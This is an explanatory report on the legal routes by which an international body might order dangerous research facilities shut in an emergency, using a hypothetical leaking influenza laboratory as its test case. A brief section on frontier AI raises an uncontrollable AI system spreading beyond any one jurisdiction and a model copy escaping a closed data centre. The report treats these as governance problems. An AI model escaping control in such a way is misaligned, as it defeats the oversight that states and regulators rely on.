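# International authority to shut down dangerous research facilities in an emergency

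## What the power would be, and what exists today

An international emergency shutdown power would allow a body that answers to many states to enter a research facility in one of them and stop work that endangers people elsewhere. No international body has a standing, general power of this kind. None can close a laboratory, a nuclear reactor or a data centre for artificial intelligence (AI) only because its experts judge it dangerous. A few bodies have narrower powers, for example over deep-sea mining.

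The three organisations with the most relevant remits are the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). WHO can declare an international health emergency, but the recommendations that follow are "non-binding advice" under the rules in its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The IAEA's Statute allows it to inspect, demand a remedy, withdraw assistance and report to the UN Security Council, but not to close a reactor. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the OPCW can suspend a state's treaty rights, recommend collective measures and refer a grave case to the UN, but it cannot shut down a plant.

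Governments deliberately left this power out of the Pandemic Agreement that the WHO's members adopted in May 2025. One clause denies the WHO secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law or policy, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Even with this clause, the agreement could not open for signature a year later because states were still deadlocked over an annex on sharing virus samples, the Hindustan Times reported in *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules under which states report outbreaks that may cross borders, took effect in September 2025. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, observed that the amendments gave the WHO no new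 powers, but eleven of the 196 participating states still rejected them, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision.

As the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021) recounts in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation in 1946 that would have been far stronger than today's IAEA. It would have had exclusive control of atomic energy, from the raw materials to the running of power plants. Because it would have owned every reactor, it could have closed any of them without a special power to do so. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, got the smaller job of checking reactors that others own.

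### What counts as a halt order

A halt order is a binding instruction to stop some or all work at a facility, with immediate or near-immediate effect.

If the power were not binding, it would only be a power to recommend, and a government that disagreed could carry on without breaking the law. Recommendations can still be useful. ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law, describes the WHO's longer-term "standing" recommendations as a possible benchmark for health measures, although they do not bind anyone.

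An inspection provides information about a plant, which can keep running throughout. If a state has signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors check that its declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. The agency reports any concerns to its Board of Governors, a group of member states. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this procedure.

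A regulator that refuses a licence normally prevents work before it begins. It can take months to decide, and the applicant has to make the case for the work. A halt order interrupts work already under way, quite possibly with permission, so whoever issues the order has to justify it. Sanctions penalise continued work but don't directly stop it. If the OPCW's members suspended a state's rights, the offending plant could still keep operating.

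A military strike can also stop work, but it puts no one under a duty to keep the work stopped, and it may leave outsiders knowing less than they did before. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and IAEA inspectors stopped their verification work in the country when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). Almost a year later, they had not returned to any of the declared facilities that the attacks had affected. The IAEA could not account for 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that it had last verified before the strikes (IAEA, 2026). A halt order that worked as intended would end with inspectors in the building and the dangerous material in a known place.

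### Sovereignty, consent and the exception

These powers are weak because of state sovereignty, the principle that each state makes and enforces the law in its own territory and that no other state or organisation may do so without its consent. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". International bodies therefore usually get their powers from the consent of states. The Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025), for example, defines a "Party" as a state or regional organisation that has consented to be bound.

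A state can consent to new international rules by staying silent. Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every participating state that fails to object in time, and most states had ten months to object to the latest set. But a government that wants to stay out can still do so, which creates a trade-off for anyone designing a shutdown power. As Chesterman writes, "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." The states most likely to host a dangerous facility may also have the most reason not to join.

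A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass a law before the treaty's duties apply to private companies. The treaty's list of prohibitions, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, begins "Each State Party", and a private chemical firm is not a state party. *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states with such legislation, lists what the law should contain: licensing for listed chemicals, penalties for offenders, and the means to host international inspections of industrial sites. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, has such a law. Its text, on the legal database PacLII, defines "international inspector", because without a definition an inspector from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would have no particular standing in Kiribati's law.

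A government is also not automatically at fault when a private laboratory causes harm abroad. Chesterman explains that international law mostly requires due diligence from states, meaning reasonable care given the activity, the science of the day and the state's own capabilities. If a state took reasonable care and something still goes wrong, its remaining duty is to notify the countries in danger. So a government that carefully assesses a risk and mistakenly concludes that it is small may not be breaking any rule, and an emergency power would have to work in that situation.

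Chapter VII of the UN Charter is the main exception. Under it the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, can respond to a threat to international peace with measures that bind all UN members, including economic sanctions and armed force, even if the target state objects at the time. States consented to this in advance by joining the UN. The Council has issued something close to a halt order, in resolutions that required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, reprocessing and work related to heavy water. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had done so.

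That is an order to a state about a national programme, and the Security Council reached it through case-by-case diplomacy. Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Council legal force that every other body lacks, but it was designed for wars. The Council has no inspectors on call for a laboratory accident and must rely on the expertise of agencies such as the IAEA. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision, so in practice the Council cannot shut down a facility in any of those countries.

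### The working parts, and a laboratory to try them on

Any power to halt research needs at least seven parts, and a gap in one of them can disable the rest.

| Part | What it has to settle |
|---|---|
| Legal source | Which treaty, resolution or law gives the body power over this place |
| Trigger | Which facts, and whose decision on those facts, bring the power into force |
| Entry | Who may go in, how soon, and with whose permission |
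| Order | What exactly must stop, and who has the duty to stop it |
| Executing authority | Who carries out the order on the ground |
| End date | When the order lapses unless somebody renews it |
| Review | Who checks the decision afterwards, and who pays for a mistake |

In a hypothetical case, a private company runs a high-containment laboratory on the edge of a capital city, where it is altering a bird influenza virus to see whether it could spread through the air between mammals. A technician believes an exhaust filter has failed and sends the maintenance records to a scientist abroad, who forwards them to the WHO. Nobody is ill. The health ministry has seen the same records and thinks the technician misread them.

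The International Health Regulations are at best a partial **legal source** for this power. They define an "event" to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so the WHO can get involved before anyone falls ill. But its temporary recommendations may cover persons, cargo, vehicles, goods and postal parcels, and the list does not mention laboratories. The regulations also exclude law enforcement and security measures from the definition of a "health measure", and closing a building against its owner's will would be such a measure.

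The **trigger** is circular because the evidence that would settle whether to act is inside the laboratory. The WHO may use a report from an unofficial source, but it must first consult the government and try to get the facts verified. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and any available information. The ministry promptly replies that it sees no danger. The WHO's Director-General could still declare a public health emergency of international concern, the organisation's formal alarm, over the ministry's objection. But that requires an "extraordinary event" that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease, and people outside the country have only a bundle of maintenance records.

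Entry to the laboratory depends first on the ministry, because international experts come only at a government's request or after it accepts an offer. If it declines, the WHO can only share what it knows with other states, and only when the risk is large enough to justify that. The ministry may decline in good faith, since it would be letting foreigners go through a company's confidential research because of one employee's suspicion, which it believes is wrong. Even if the ministry agrees, the company may still refuse, and entry then depends on whether national law obliges the company to let the experts in.

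The later parts could fail even under a stronger treaty that had let the team in to confirm that the filter was broken. The **order** should require a safe state, the condition in which a stopped facility poses no new danger. An order to stop all work would be a bad one, because infected animals need care or humane killing, the fans have to keep air flowing inwards, and somebody must watch the freezers. Describing the safe state for a particular building takes people who know the building, and most of them work for the company. The order also has to go to the right party. If the treaty binds only the state, the international body must tell the government to tell the company, and the ministry can use the second step to delay.

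**Executing authority** could go to the operator, the national regulator, an international team or armed forces. The operator thinks it has done nothing wrong, and the regulator belongs to a government that doubts the danger. An international team might have the skill but would have no police powers and probably too few people. Chesterman notes that the whole IAEA has around 2,500 staff, less than a quarter as many as Tokyo's fire department. Soldiers could seize the laboratory, but they could also breach the containment that the operation was supposed to protect.

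It is hard to choose a sensible end date before anyone knows how serious the fault is. One option is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The WHO's temporary recommendations, for example, expire after three months. The Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. For the influenza laboratory, three months might be too short to replace the ventilation but long enough to ruin an experiment with live animals. Repeated extensions would turn the emergency measure into a ban that no legislature had voted for.

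Finally, the company would want a **review** if the shutdown was a mistake. The ministry may have been right that the filter was sound, in which case the company would have lost its animals, staff time and perhaps its investors to a false alarm. International organisations and their staff are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. Under the IAEA's Statute, disputes about what the Statute means go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties settle them another way, but only states can be parties to cases there, so the company would need its government to take up its case. A wrong decision to leave a laboratory open is even harder to review, because there is no obvious claimant if nothing goes wrong.

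### Why people now ask this about AI

Private companies develop most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A treaty about it would therefore place the duty on governments while companies did the work, the same difficulty as with the influenza laboratory. Chesterman adds that a harmful AI system may not stay within one jurisdiction, and may be impossible to tie to any. He also doubts that a state would raise the alarm about an uncontrollable system of its own, and recalls Moscow's initial silence after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. He thinks an AI emergency could be grave enough to justify action by the Security Council.

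*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, found many designed to enforce standards or restrictions. One, by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, is a "global watchdog agency" with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people in every area). The review found comparatively few designs for emergency response, and raised the concern that an international body might act far too slowly once a dangerous system was already in use. In July 2026, a breach involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave this debate a real incident to examine.

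The influenza case applies only partly to a data centre. Cutting the power to a computer hall is much simpler than making a room full of infected animals safe, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and closing the building would not contain a copy that had already left it. The leading developers are also mostly American and Chinese, so the UN Security Council, the only existing body that can bind states against their will, would need the governments of the companies it might have to stop to agree or at least abstain.

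## Where an international power to close a facility could come from

Unlike states, international organisations have only the powers that states gave them for a particular purpose. The International Court of Justice called this rule the "principle of speciality" in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). An international body would therefore need a grant of power to halt work at the influenza laboratory. That power could plausibly come from five sources: a new treaty, the Security Council, the unwritten powers of an existing agency, delegation within a legal order like the European Union's, or outright ownership of the laboratory.

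### A treaty that each state enforces at home

A treaty could name the facilities it covers, set up a body to monitor them, and oblige every member to make that body's halt orders binding in its own law. The duty to enforce matters most, because it closes the gap between state and company seen in the influenza case. In some countries courts apply treaties directly, so a carefully drafted clause might be enough. In others, such as the United Kingdom, parliament would first have to pass a statute.

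A treaty on emergency shutdowns could copy the way courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which most states have joined, national courts must enforce these awards and can refuse only on a short list of grounds, such as a failure to notify the losing side. Under a similar shutdown treaty, the national regulator would serve the order on the company within hours, and a judge could refuse to enforce it only on grounds such as the international body having named the wrong building or skipped a required step. The analogy is loose, because arbitration awards are mostly about money and both sides agreed beforehand to accept the arbitrator. Judges would probably want more say over an order to close a laboratory whose owner had not agreed to the process.

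Such a treaty would take years to negotiate and ratify, but once it was in force, an order to close a facility could take effect the day it was issued. States have already gone part of the way in public health. *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath 2016) recounts that in 2005 the WHO's members authorised its Director-General to use broad new emergency powers, which practitioners in other fields envied. Heath adds that severe shortages of money and enforcement capacity left the organisation far weaker than many insiders wished. So governments will sometimes agree in advance to let an outside official declare an emergency, but they have been much less willing to let that official give orders.

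A state that joins a treaty can usually leave it. The main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties all allow withdrawal at roughly three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear treaty. If a treaty on emergency shutdowns had the same clause, a government could withdraw to escape any order that lasted longer than the notice period, unless the treaty kept existing orders in force after a withdrawal.

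The most important states also might not sign a treaty creating this power. *International AI Institutions* notes a shift in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. That shift might do little harm to a scheme for sharing information, but it would prevent an international power to close facilities from working, because a non-binding agreement cannot oblige a national court to enforce anything.

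### An order from the Security Council

The Security Council can use its Chapter VII powers only after it determines, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. No other UN body can bind an unwilling state in this way, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), a non-binding advisory opinion about the cost of peacekeeping. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, could recommend that a state close a laboratory, but only the Council could order coercive action.

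The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and lawyers can argue about whether a technology could be one. The Council has applied the term to more than invasions. In Resolution 1540 (2004) it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat without identifying a particular aggressor, and ordered every state to pass laws to keep them from terrorists and other private groups. In Resolution 2177 (2014) it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. An advocate could argue from this that a laboratory about to start an epidemic is also a threat.

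The Security Council has no comparable precedent for acting against a lawful research programme that has not yet harmed anyone. The weapons covered by Resolution 1540 were already under treaty restrictions, and Ebola had killed more than two thousand people by the time the Council acted. Even then, the Council mostly asked states to send help and keep borders open. A deeper concern is that if every risky technology counts as a threat to the peace, the Council's fifteen members could regulate nearly anything, a power the other UN members never agreed to give them.

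Both sides can cite the International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion. The judges called the UN's purposes "broad indeed" but not unlimited, and held that states keep their freedom of action in matters they have not entrusted to the organisation. But they also presumed that the UN acts within its powers when it takes action appropriate to one of its stated purposes. They noted that the Charter contains no procedure for testing whether such an action is valid, because its drafters had rejected proposals to give the court the final say on what the Charter means. If the Security Council declared a laboratory a threat to the peace, there would be no regular way to overturn the decision, so the main obstacle is getting the votes for it.

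The five permanent members can use the veto to protect friendly states as well as themselves. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but it has no such rule for votes under Chapter VII.

The Security Council can act very quickly when no permanent member objects. On 14 July 1960 it authorised military assistance to the Congo, and by 18 July the Secretary-General could report that some 3,500 troops had arrived. But the Congolese government had asked for that help. The Council has no troops of its own, so it would need much longer to assemble a force for a country that meant to resist. Article 43 of the Charter envisaged standing agreements under which states would hold forces ready for the Council, but no state has ever concluded one. In 1962 the International Court of Justice denied that this left the Council "impotent in the face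 of an emergency situation". The Council can still make ad hoc arrangements with willing states, as it did for the inspectors it sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

A Council order to stop dangerous work would normally bind governments, so it would affect the company that runs the influenza laboratory only when the company's own government acted. A treaty that doesn't oblige governments to enforce it leaves the same gap between state and company.

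### Powers that nobody wrote down

Relying on implied powers would require the least from governments, because none would have to sign anything new. The WHO or the IAEA would argue that it cannot do the job its founders gave it unless it can stop dangerous work, so they must have meant it to have that power.

The argument comes from *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), another opinion of the International Court of Justice. In 1948 attackers had killed several people working for the UN, including Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible state, for itself and for the victims. The Charter did not cover this, so the judges reasoned from the UN's functions. The UN sends people into dangerous places, and an agent who had to rely on his home government for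 protection might not stay independent of it. The UN also could not work effectively if each claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. The judges concluded that an organisation has those unwritten powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties".

"Essential" is a strict standard, and the power at issue in 1949 was modest. The UN gained the right to present a claim, but the government on the other side could still reject it, and no tribunal could hear the case without that government's consent. A halt order differs in kind because it would immediately bind someone who had not agreed to it.

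*Certain Expenses* extended the UN's powers further. Several members, including the Soviet Union and France, had refused to pay for peacekeeping operations, and opponents argued that the General Assembly had no authority to charge members for them. The International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to five, that the costs of the operations in the Congo and the Middle East were ordinary expenses of the organisation. The presumption that the UN acts within its powers comes from this case, and a lawyer for an agency seeking wider powers would certainly cite it.

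Even under the International Court of Justice's generous reading of the UN General Assembly's powers in its 1962 opinion, Certain Expenses of the United Nations, only the Security Council could close a laboratory without the host government's consent. The opinion dealt partly with the Middle East force that the Assembly created in November 1956, within days of its first ceasefire resolution. The Secretary-General told the Assembly that it could set up the force but could not station it in any country whose government refused. The troops entered Egypt with Egypt's consent, and the court relied on that consent when it held that the operation was not enforcement. It said much the same about bodies that the Assembly creates to investigate or observe, because how the UN uses them also depends on the consent of the states concerned.

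In 1996 the International Court of Justice set a limit on the powers of specialised agencies. The WHO's assembly had asked whether using nuclear weapons in war would be unlawful, given their effects on health and the environment. The court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. It accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures to protect people. But it reasoned that those health effects are the same whether or not the weapons are used legally, so the question of legality fell outside the WHO's work.

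The WHO had a good argument for asking the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons was legal. Its experts had concluded that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, which left prevention as the only treatment, and prevention seemed to require knowing what the law forbids. The court answered that the WHO may undertake only the forms of prevention that its constitution gives it. Disarmament is the responsibility of the UN's political organs. The judges added that the idea of a specialised agency would mean very little if an agency could take up any subject that affected its goals. The WHO's assembly had voted for the request by the required majority, but a correct vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. The court was willing to consider the subject itself, and on the same day it gave the General Assembly an opinion on a very similar question.

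A virus leaking from the influenza laboratory is plainly a health matter, and the 1996 opinion's phrase about hazardous activities would support the WHO if it prepared vaccines, warned neighbouring countries or kept a team on standby. Closing the laboratory would go far beyond those measures. A military laboratory that might be making a weapon could be more dangerous, yet the WHO would have a weaker claim to act there because disarmament lies outside its field. No agency could claim authority over a data centre merely because an AI system might one day damage something the agency looks after.

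An implied power also cannot override an express limit. The judges quoted an older ruling that an international body may use its functions fully "in so far as the Statute does not impose restrictions upon it". This counts against an implied closure power for both the IAEA, whose Statute lists its remedies without including closure, and the WHO, whose members ruled out such orders in the Pandemic Agreement. It is hard to argue that a power is necessarily implied when the founders could have included it and chose not to.

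An agency that relied on implied powers could act at once, but its legal position might stay uncertain for years. The WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons in May 1993, and the court declined to give one in July 1996. During a wait like that, a government that doubted the agency's authority would refuse it entry.

### Delegation inside the European Union

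EU law can bind companies and individuals directly, and it takes priority over national law. An EU agency with the right powers can therefore give a firm an order without going through a national ministry. In rulings that began with a dispute about scrap metal more than sixty years ago, the EU's judges have worked out how much power such an agency may hold.

In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, ran the European Coal and Steel Community. To keep the price of imported scrap in line with the domestic price, it made steelmakers that used scrap pay into a fund, and it left two private-law bodies to manage the fund and calculate the payments. Two Italian sister companies called Meroni did not pay on time. In October 1956 the High Authority ordered them to pay without explaining how the amounts had been calculated. It argued that it did not have to give full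 reasons itself because it had delegated the task.

The judges annulled both orders in 1958. As Patrin (2021) explains in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, they gave two grounds that still matter. First, the High Authority would have had to state reasons and publish data if it had done the work itself, so it could not free its delegates from those duties. Second, it could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court could check against objective criteria. If a delegate has wide discretion, its choices replace those of the body the treaty made responsible. Lawyers call this limit on delegation the Meroni doctrine.

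Patrin, who worked from the case's archived files, shows that this second ground was not central to the dispute. The companies complained mainly of discrimination and missing information. The Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, mainly wanted the companies to be able to challenge the levy in court and was not very worried about delegation itself. The judges added the rule about discretion on their own initiative.

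The major modern test came from the financial crisis, when many governments feared that short selling (selling shares one does not own, in the hope of buying them more cheaply later) was driving prices down. A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member, asked the EU's judges to strike the power down. It argued that the agency had too much political discretion and that the regulation had the wrong legal basis. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Advocate General's concern that agencies might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". He advised the judges to annul the power, arguing that it went beyond what a measure to harmonise the internal market could include, according to the court's press release *Advocate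 General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013).

The judges upheld it in January 2014, and their reasons read almost like a specification for an emergency power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), sets out the conditions:

- There must be a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
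- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA must consider how far its measure would address the threat, and the measure must not damage markets out of proportion to its benefits.
- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, a body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system, and notify the national authorities concerned.
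- It must review each measure at least every three months.

The Commission could also define in more detail what counts as a threat, and courts could review ESMA's actions. Given these limits, the judges found the power "precisely delineated" and compatible with the EU treaties. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* calls the judgment disappointing, partly because it is so brief and does not fully engage with the Advocate General's arguments.

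ESMA used the power in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. From 16 March 2020 investors had to report short positions above 0.1 per cent, down from 0.2 per cent. The order was addressed to "natural or legal persons", so it applied to investors directly, and it took effect on the day ESMA adopted it. ESMA renewed it three times and let it lapse in March 2021, when it judged that markets no longer met the definition of an emergency, according to *Reporting threshold for net short positions returns to 0.2%* (2021) from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. The order only required reporting, which is far milder than a ban and easier to impose than the closure of a laboratory. Still, it is an example of an agency above the state issuing a temporary emergency order to private parties within a day.

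Most of the ESMA conditions would work well for the influenza laboratory. An agency could step in only when the danger crossed borders and the national regulator had failed, and it would have to review its decision every three months. The requirement for objective criteria is much harder to meet. A judge can check a rule such as "stop work if the exhaust filter of a high-containment laboratory fails", but "stop any experiment that looks too dangerous" is close to the open discretion that the Meroni judges forbade. The frightening cases are often new ones for which nobody has yet written a rule, so a strict version of Meroni would leave an agency less able to act on them than on familiar faults.

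The bigger limit is geographic, because neither the EU nor Euratom, its sister organisation for nuclear energy, can give orders to a laboratory in China or the United States. This route depends on a shared court and on national judges who accept that shared law overrides national law, and Europe took decades to develop both. Within its territory, the EU could go further than it has, and Euratom already has some direct powers over nuclear operators.

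### Owning the dangerous work

The main model for ownership is the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Chesterman recounts that the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting every nation use atomic energy peacefully. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee drew on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's leading scientific voice. The result became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

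The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone was unlikely to work if nations ran their own plants. Making fuel for a power station and making the core of a bomb involve many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge the intentions of the people running the plant. The report proposed moving the dangerous steps from national control to an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium, own the plants that made material fit for bombs, and carry out research on atomic explosives. National bodies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. The Authority's plants would be spread across several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil, and any seizure would clearly warn the others.

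Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan to the UN commission, kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals but added swift and certain penalties for states that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from them. Baruch thought the agreement would be worthless without these additions. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the Soviet Union would probably reject the plan because of them, since it relied on its veto in a UN where it was usually outnumbered.

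Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, with controls to follow. He refused any change to the veto. Both sides cared a great deal about the order. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while other countries opened their mines and factories to an Authority that Moscow expected Western states to dominate. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check on other countries. At the end of December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement to go further and never got it. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed something close to the reverse. As Chesterman describes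 it, states would spread nuclear materials and expertise widely in return for promises of peaceful use.

The Authority's managers could have stopped a plant by instructing their own staff, without a declaration of emergency or a right of entry. However, an owner has an interest in keeping its plant running, and the plan put the operator and the main safety authority in the same organization. A host government could also have used soldiers to seize a plant, which is why Baruch cared so much about penalties.

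International ownership would be harder to arrange today than in 1946, when there were few nuclear plants and governments owned them. Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses are spread across universities, companies and ministries, and private firms own most of the leading AI data centres. States would have to buy or expropriate the private facilities before an international body could give them orders.

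### Speed, reach and consent

| Route | Speed of an order | Whom it reaches | Consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with national enforcement | Hours or days, after years of negotiation | Member states, and companies through national law | Each state, when it joins |
| Security Council | Days if the permanent members allow it | All UN members | Nine Council votes and no veto; the host need not agree |
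| Implied powers | Immediate, but open to challenge for years | The agency's members, within its field | In practice the host, on the day |
| Delegation as in the EU | One day in ESMA's case, inside a system that took decades to build | Companies and people inside the bloc | Each state, when it joins and through common lawmaking |
| International ownership | Immediate | The owner's own staff | The host gives up the work altogether |

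Every route depends on states' consent, but the routes differ in when states give it. Implied powers are a poor basis for anything stronger than advice, because a government that can still refuse during an emergency will do so when it most objects to the order. Consent is far more useful if states give it years earlier, before anyone knows whose laboratory will fail. This favours the treaty, with limits borrowed from the short-selling case: a defined trigger, a first chance for the national regulator to act, a review every three months and a court where the company can challenge the order.

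The Security Council could then order closures in states that stayed out of the treaty, but only if no permanent member objected. Neither the treaty nor the Council could force a closure in a permanent member that refused to join.

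## How an emergency is declared, and the cost of getting it wrong

Even if a treaty carefully defined its trigger, someone would have to decide, on incomplete evidence, that a real emergency had begun. The WHO's Director-General has made this kind of decision repeatedly since 2009, under a written procedure and in public view. That record is probably the best guide to how an international trigger works in practice.

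### From a first report to a declaration

The procedure begins when officials in the state where the event occurred answer four questions in an annex to the International Health Regulations: whether the event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Some diseases, such as smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza, require notification after a single case. A broken laboratory filter might not produce two yes answers if nobody is ill, especially if the ministry making the assessment doubts that the filter is broken.

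The WHO gives limited protection to people who send it unofficial reports, like the maintenance records in the influenza case. It must share the information with other states and may keep the source confidential only where that is "duly justified", so the technician could not count on staying anonymous.

If the Director-General believes that an emergency is under way, he must consult the government. If the government agrees, he can declare the emergency at once and then ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must get the committee's advice on whether to declare an emergency before he decides. He chooses the committee from a standing roster, and it should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state can argue its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee only advises; the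 Director-General makes the final decision, and no government can veto a declaration about its own territory. States probably accepted this because a declaration imposes no binding obligations.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the current Director-General, used the faster route in May 2026. WHO Africa reports that a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May. Two days later, after consulting the Congolese and Ugandan governments, Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern without first convening a committee. He told the World Health Assembly that no Director-General had done this before, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*.

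WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the Director-General's reasons under each part of the legal definition. The event was extraordinary because Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had also tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than the one detected. The event put other states at risk because two infected travellers had reached Uganda's capital, Kampala. It also needed international coordination. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and three days later he issued temporary recommendations.

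In those recommendations, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) asked the two affected countries to monitor every contact of a patient for 21 days and to screen departing travellers. It did not advise other countries to suspend flights or refuse entry. Such advice lasts at most three months, so WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) issued a new set in August, and the WHO (2026) updated its advice again on 27 November. A government can impose stricter border controls than the WHO advises if it meets certain conditions, such as having scientific grounds. If the controls seriously disrupt travel or trade, the government must explain them to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

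The influenza laboratory's case would take the slower route because the health ministry disputes the danger. This might add only a few days, but the committee would be studying the same maintenance records as everyone else.

### Advice that came before the law

The WHO's members wrote this procedure after the organisation had acted without one. In 2003 a new disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), spread from southern China to about thirty countries. The regulations at the time dated from 1969 and covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO nevertheless advised travellers in April 2003 to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong province, and later to Beijing and Toronto. Canadian officials protested, and the WHO withdrew the advice about Toronto within a week.

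*The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) finds that the WHO had no explicit legal mandate for such advice. The nearest basis was a clause in its constitution that makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". But the constitution also allows emergency aid only when governments request or accept it, and Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal doubt how far governments had accepted the WHO's new role. The advice was not binding, but it still damaged the political and economic interests of the places it named.

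Most governments judged the response to SARS a success, and in 2005 they revised the International Health Regulations to include the powers the WHO had improvised. Scholars disagree about whether international organizations usually keep or lose the powers they gain in emergencies, but here the WHO's members made a temporary expansion permanent. An agency with an unclear mandate can apparently act first and get approval later if the results are good.

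This precedent would be little help to an agency that wanted to issue halt orders. The WHO could publish advice about Toronto without anyone's cooperation, and travellers could decide whether to follow it. A halt order works only if someone at the laboratory obeys it or someone else enforces it. A company that lost an experiment to an unauthorised order would also be unlikely to wait two years for governments to approve the power.

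### Too early, too late

The WHO's critics have accused it of both kinds of error, sometimes within a few years of each other.

| Outbreak | First warning to the WHO | Declaration | Gap | Main criticism afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 "swine flu" | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 days | Overreaction, and secrecy about the advisers |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | Far too slow |
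| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | At least a week late, and widely ignored |

The dates of first warning are approximate because each outbreak had earlier signs that people missed or did not pass on. The Ebola date is when the WHO publicly reported the outbreak in Guinea.

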